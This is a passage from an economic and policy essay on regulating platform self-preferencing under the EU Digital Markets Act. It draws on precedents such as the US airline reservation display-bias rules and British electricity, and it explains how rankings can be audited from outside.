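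Coverage influenced the relative price of home heating oil but not that of residual fuel oil, a heavy fuel burned mainly by power stations, factories and ships. The same companies sold both, so residual fuel oil serves as a control. If heavy coverage had coincided with a change in the companies' costs, both prices should have moved. Heating oil is politically sensitive because households buy it, but the companies may also have wanted to keep their goodwill whatever Congress did, and the comparison cannot rule this out.

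Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1990), in *Regulation via Threats*, found that large, visible companies limited price increases for diesel fuel oil when television covered the industry heavily. They showed less restraint when the government was busy with other issues, or when unrest in the Middle East gave them an outside reason to charge more. Google can similarly point to competition from chatbots as an outside reason for rebuilding its results around AI answers.

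### British electricity in the 1990s

After Britain privatised its electricity industry, two companies, National Power and PowerGen, dominated generation. Customers use nearly as much electricity when the price rises, so most economic models predicted very high prices. Wolfram (1999), in *Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market*, found that prices were above cost but much lower than predicted. She offers three possible reasons: regulatory constraints, the threat of new entrants, and the generators' financial contracts.

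Contracts matter because a generator that has already sold most of its output at a fixed price gains little from a higher market price. If it produces 100 units and has sold 80 in advance, a £1 rise in the market price earns it £20 instead of £100. In 1995 and 1996 the two companies' bids were roughly what this explanation predicts, so fear of the regulator may have done little more to restrain them. But the companies began to use more of their market power late in 1996, soon after their promise to keep average prices below a cap expired. Electricity is therefore weaker evidence than oil that a threat alone restrains a company, but it suggests that a temporary promise restrains a company only while it lasts.

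### Airline screens, 1984 to 2004

The closest precedent for Article 6(5) of the DMA is a US rule on airline reservation systems. Travel agents used these systems to look up and book flights, and in 1984 airlines owned five of the six, including American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. American Airlines found in 1981 that more than half of Sabre's sales came from the first line of the screen and almost 92% from the first screen. An airline that controlled the order of flights could therefore take passengers from its competitors.

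The US Department of Justice said in comments filed in 2003 that the owners listed their own flights more prominently and left out information about rivals' flights. It said they also loaded their own fare cuts first and their own fare increases last, and in extreme cases deleted a competitor's sale fares.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned biased displays in computer reservation systems in 1984. Each system could choose its own ranking criteria, but it had to disclose them to the airlines and could not use an airline's identity to order flights. It also had to offer at least one display that covered all participating airlines. These rules were a practical benchmark, and conduct was easy to observe because an airline could check its position on any travel agent's screen.

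The US Department of Justice concluded that the rules had ended display bias without serious enforcement problems. It based this conclusion on the enforcement record, not on measurements of the screens. However, regulators had to keep adding detail to the rules as complaints came in. According to the Federal Register (1997), for example, Galileo changed Apollo's flight display, allegedly to favour the airlines that owned it.

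According to the same comments, however, the system owners estimated in 1988, four years after the ban, that bias still brought their airlines 9% to 15% of the ticket revenue sold through their systems, or about $900 million to $1.5 billion. They used these estimates to decide how large a discount to give travel agents, so they had reason to get them right. The ban may have displaced bias on a large scale, from the order in which flights were listed to the information itself, which was often more up to date and reliable for the owner's flights.

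Rules meant to weaken the systems' market power were much less effective than those that stopped airlines from favouring themselves on the screen. The number of systems fell from six to four, and even Sabre's economists estimated that booking fees rose by about 4.8% a year from 1993 to 2002. The systems' owners evaded or ignored a ban on tying travel agents' commissions to the use of their system.

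The airlines sold their systems between 1997 and 2003. The department thought the bias rules may have been one reason, since an airline that cannot bias the display in its own favor gains less from owning the system.

The rules had an expiry date, so the government had to decide periodically whether to keep them. The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of them in January 2004, because US airlines no longer owned the systems and sold more tickets on their own websites. The department kept the ban on display bias until 31 July because it expected some systems to bias their displays immediately if the ban lapsed without notice. Twenty years of supervision had changed what the screens showed, but bias was still profitable. Sabre and Amadeus already appeared to be planning to sell favourable positions to airlines, and a consultant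 told FlightGlobal that "pay for position" would creep into the American market.

### Three ways to keep watch

Modern authorities supervise platforms through the DMA, through requirements written for one company at a time, or through a court order.

| | DMA | UK conduct requirements | Court supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How problems come to light | Yearly reports, public workshops, complaints | Monitoring by the CMA, complaints | The winning party goes back to the judge |
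| What the authority or claimant must prove | A breach, but not harm | Entrenched market power, and that each requirement is proportionate | A violation of the law, then disobedience |
| What the company must show | That its measures are effective | If it wants an exemption, that the benefits outweigh the harm | That it complied with the order |
| Speed in practice | 13 to 28 months from opening a case to a fine | About nine months to designate a company, then time to write requirements | Epic won its injunction in 2021, and Apple's fee fell to zero in 2025 |

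Gatekeepers must report each year on how they comply with the DMA. Competitors, consumer groups and researchers can question them at public workshops moderated by the European Commission. The Commission held workshops in June and July 2025 for Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft and published the recordings, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Most of the work takes place in private talks between the Commission and the companies.

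The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, credits the Act with increasing the use of alternative browsers and enabling new services built on users' exported data, among other gains. The Commission was assessing its own work, but it acknowledged that some gatekeepers had chosen approaches that may delay or limit compliance. By April it had opened seven cases, fined Apple and Meta, and closed one case after Apple changed its design. The other four were still open, including the two that led to Google's fines in July.

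A yearly report keeps attention on a company, but the company writes it, and Google filed two in a row without changing its search measures. The reports would put more pressure on gatekeepers if they had to include data that outsiders could check, such as clicks on rivals' links before and after each change.

In Britain, the CMA can set conduct requirements for a single company and adjust them later, but it must first give the company strategic market status. Breaking a requirement can bring a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide turnover. Apple and Google avoided formal app store requirements by making voluntary commitments, which carry no fines. Unlike Article 6(5), the British law lets a company defend its conduct by showing that the benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition.

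Courts are slow at first but can get results very quickly at the end, as when Apple made changes overnight after the contempt ruling. Epic had to meet the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove contempt, but it could use internal documents that a company would be unlikely to volunteer in a compliance report. Penalties with a low cap, like the Dutch one on Apple, are a poor substitute for court enforcement.

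Costs are hard to compare. When the Commission proposed the DMA in 2020, it planned for about 80 enforcement staff. The companies pay for their own compliance, and the Commission's review discusses this cost but gives no figure. In court, the parties bear much of the expense, and even PriceRunner, which won, had to pay part of Google's legal costs.

### How to audit a ranking from outside

Researchers can monitor a ranking without the platform's permission:

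1. Choose a list of common searches in advance, so that nobody can pick the ones that look worst.
2. Run them every week from a browser with no history, in several countries, including one that the rule does not cover.
3. Save each page, with the position, size, price, rating and owner of every result.
4. Estimate the rank differential between the platform's products and others.
5. Compare sales or clicks for products in the same position.

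Weekly searches of this kind detected Amazon's ranking change in October 2023. They work well for identifying when a ranking changes, but not for judging whether it was fair to begin with, because the rank differential does not account for unobserved reasons buyers like a product.

The fifth step addresses this problem. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, call a ranking biased if a different order would have left buyers and sellers better off as a group. They describe a platform's ranking by a score for each product:

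score = κ₁·ln(price) + κ₂·appeal + ψ·(1 if the platform favours the product, otherwise 0) + chance

Appeal is how much buyers like the product at its price, regardless of where it appears. If κ₁ is zero, the platform ranks purely by what buyers want. If κ₁ equals κ₂, it ranks roughly by expected revenue, which suits sellers. Any mixture in between can be unbiased, so an authority does not have to decide how a platform should balance buyers' and sellers' interests. The ranking is biased if ψ is not zero, as with θ in Teng's model of the App Store.

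The test follows from the formula. Suppose two ebooks cost the same and each appears in fifth place, on different days. The rival's book sells 100 copies and the platform's sells 50. Readers evidently liked the rival's book more, so an unbiased platform would have ranked it higher. If the platform's products regularly sell less than rivals' products in the same position at the same price, the platform has placed its own too high.

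Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two methods in simulated markets where they knew the true bias. The sales test gave the right answer in 98% of cases and the rank differential in 78%. When there was no bias, the rank differential was right only 13% of the time. The simulation included a hidden trait that buyers cared about, which was bound to put the rank differential at a disadvantage, but hidden traits are common in real markets. The sales test also used perfect sales figures, which researchers rarely have.

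With real data, the two methods disagreed:

| Ranking | Products the platform might favour | Rank differential | Sales test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kindle Daily Deal, 2022 | Amazon's own ebooks | 5 places too high | 43 places too high |
| Spotify's New Music Friday, 2017 | Songs from major labels, which part-own Spotify | 1 place too high | 4 places too low |
| Expedia hotel searches, 2013 | Hotels that belong to chains | Less than 1 place too low | About 2 places too low |

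For Spotify, the rank differential suggests favouritism towards the major labels, while the sales test suggests bias against them. An authority that relied on the rank differential could have punished Spotify for favouring songs it may have been biased against.

The Kindle figure of 43 places cannot be literally right, because Amazon's books ranked about 17th on average in a list of only about 50 titles. When Reimers and Waldfogel removed the bias in their full model, Amazon's books fell from 17th to about 41st. The actual order cost readers about 3.3% of their surplus and sellers 5.3% of revenue, which is modest for such a large distortion. They inferred sales from Amazon's bestseller ranks, and the data may not have counted borrowed and purchased Kindle books in the same way. They call the results illustrations of the method rather than findings about the platforms.

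The method suits shops better than Google's result pages, which have no single order to test when one result is a link and another is a box with a map. Clicks could replace sales as a measure, but a box that answers the question on the page may satisfy users without a click.

### The data that platforms keep

A full audit needs three things that outsiders rarely see: what each person was shown, what they then bought or clicked, and how much a product's position adds to its sales. The third is the hardest to measure, because good products usually rank high and would sell well anyway. The cleanest method is to shuffle the results at random for some users. Expedia did this in 121,545 of the 399,342 hotel searches it released for a data competition in 2013, which is why researchers still use that data.

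Reimers and Waldfogel point out that regulators could easily obtain such data. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on large platforms, gives approved researchers access to data for studying "systemic risk", but when they wrote it was unclear whether that includes self-preferencing. Until researchers have access, the public depends on authorities to run the test and publish the results.

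The company could do part of the work instead. *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) proposes a protocol for a platform to show that it treats its own products fairly. The test is whether the platform gives its products the same position as comparable products from others, with comparability judged by both product features and buyers' choices. This would fit the DMA, which already requires gatekeepers to show that their measures are effective, but someone would still have to check the data.

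### Mistakes, vague rules and capture

Critics argue that permanent scrutiny will punish useful conduct, since neutral rankings can raise prices and publishers' revenue fell after the French advertising settlement. The airline record suggests how to limit such mistakes. The US Department of Justice recommended a fixed ban only for conduct that is very likely to do harm and has few benefits. Display bias met that standard because it misled travel agents and gave them no useful information. The department wanted to drop most of the other rules because their benefits were doubtful or the conduct they banned could be efficient.

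A map or date picker on a search page is harder to classify than a reordered list of flights because it both favours Google and helps the user. A fixed ban is therefore easier to justify for the order of similar results than for features that improve the page. A British-style exemption for proven benefits would suit those features better, although Google would usually hold the evidence.

A second complaint is that "fair" has no definite meaning. Katz (2024), in *Does it Matter if Competition is Fair or on the Merits*, argues that the usual criteria for fairness do not reliably show whether self-preferencing strengthens or weakens competition, and that the criteria for competition "on the merits" have the same weakness, so traditional antitrust is no clearer. Broad rules can also fail on appeal. In 2000 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, proposed a general licence condition banning generators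 from abusing substantial market power, but the Competition Commission upheld an appeal against it in 2001 (Oxera, *Market power in the power market*, 2018). The airline rule lasted because it banned a specific practice, using an airline's identity to order flights, so a company could tell what it had to do even if the rule could not show who benefited.

Supervisors who meet the same companies for years may also come to share their views, which economists call capture. The DMA depends heavily on private dialogue, and its review acknowledges that outsiders want to know more about those talks. Some of those outsiders may not be independent either, and after discussions with civil society groups the Commission tightened the rules on disclosing workshop participants' ties to gatekeepers. Rivals can also try to capture a regulator. Comparison sites and airlines, for example, disagree about what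 a fair Google results page looks like. Publishing the data behind each decision would help guard against capture by gatekeepers or rivals, and an expiry date like the one in the airline rules forces a regulator to justify the rules again.

### Tariff threats and European fines

Political pressure can also stop an authority from using the powers it has. Six of the seven gatekeepers the Commission had designated by spring 2026 were American, and the Trump administration treats European digital rules as a trade grievance. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, Küsters used a database of documents about the DMA to examine whether this pressure has weakened enforcement. Formal decisions averaged 1.34 a month between March 2024 and Trump's return to office in January 2025, and 0.85 a month afterwards, a drop of 37%. The number of workshop records fell from 12 to 4, while press releases became more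 frequent.

These rates amount to about 14 decisions in each period, though the second period was six months longer. Many early decisions under a law are made only once, such as which services it covers, so some decline was likely. The workshop count is doubtful because the Commission held workshops for six companies in the summer of 2025 alone. Küsters says the figures are consistent with political influence but do not prove it. He also cites reports that the Commission had prepared a large fine against Google over search and held it back under American diplomatic pressure.

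The Commission did fine Google on 23 July 2026, two months after he wrote (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The US Trade Representative said the same day that the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). A day later, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs and a possible investigation under Section 301, a US law against unfair foreign trade practices (Gulf News, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026). Google still rebuilt its European pages in September.

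Pressure of this kind can work even if it blocks no decisions, as long as it leads platforms to expect that the Commission will hesitate to impose daily penalties. Delay also harms rivals, which lose traffic each month that a finished case is held up.

Küsters proposes moving DMA cases to an independent European authority with a fixed mandate and a protected budget. He argues that the Commission may decide which cases to take first but may not shelve a confirmed breach to avoid tariffs. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls timely and consistent enforcement essential. An independent authority would be harder to pressure, although governments could still amend the law under the threat of tariffs. Private lawsuits are harder for a government to trade away, because a claimant like PriceRunner can go to a national court without asking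 the Commission, though usually only years after the harm.
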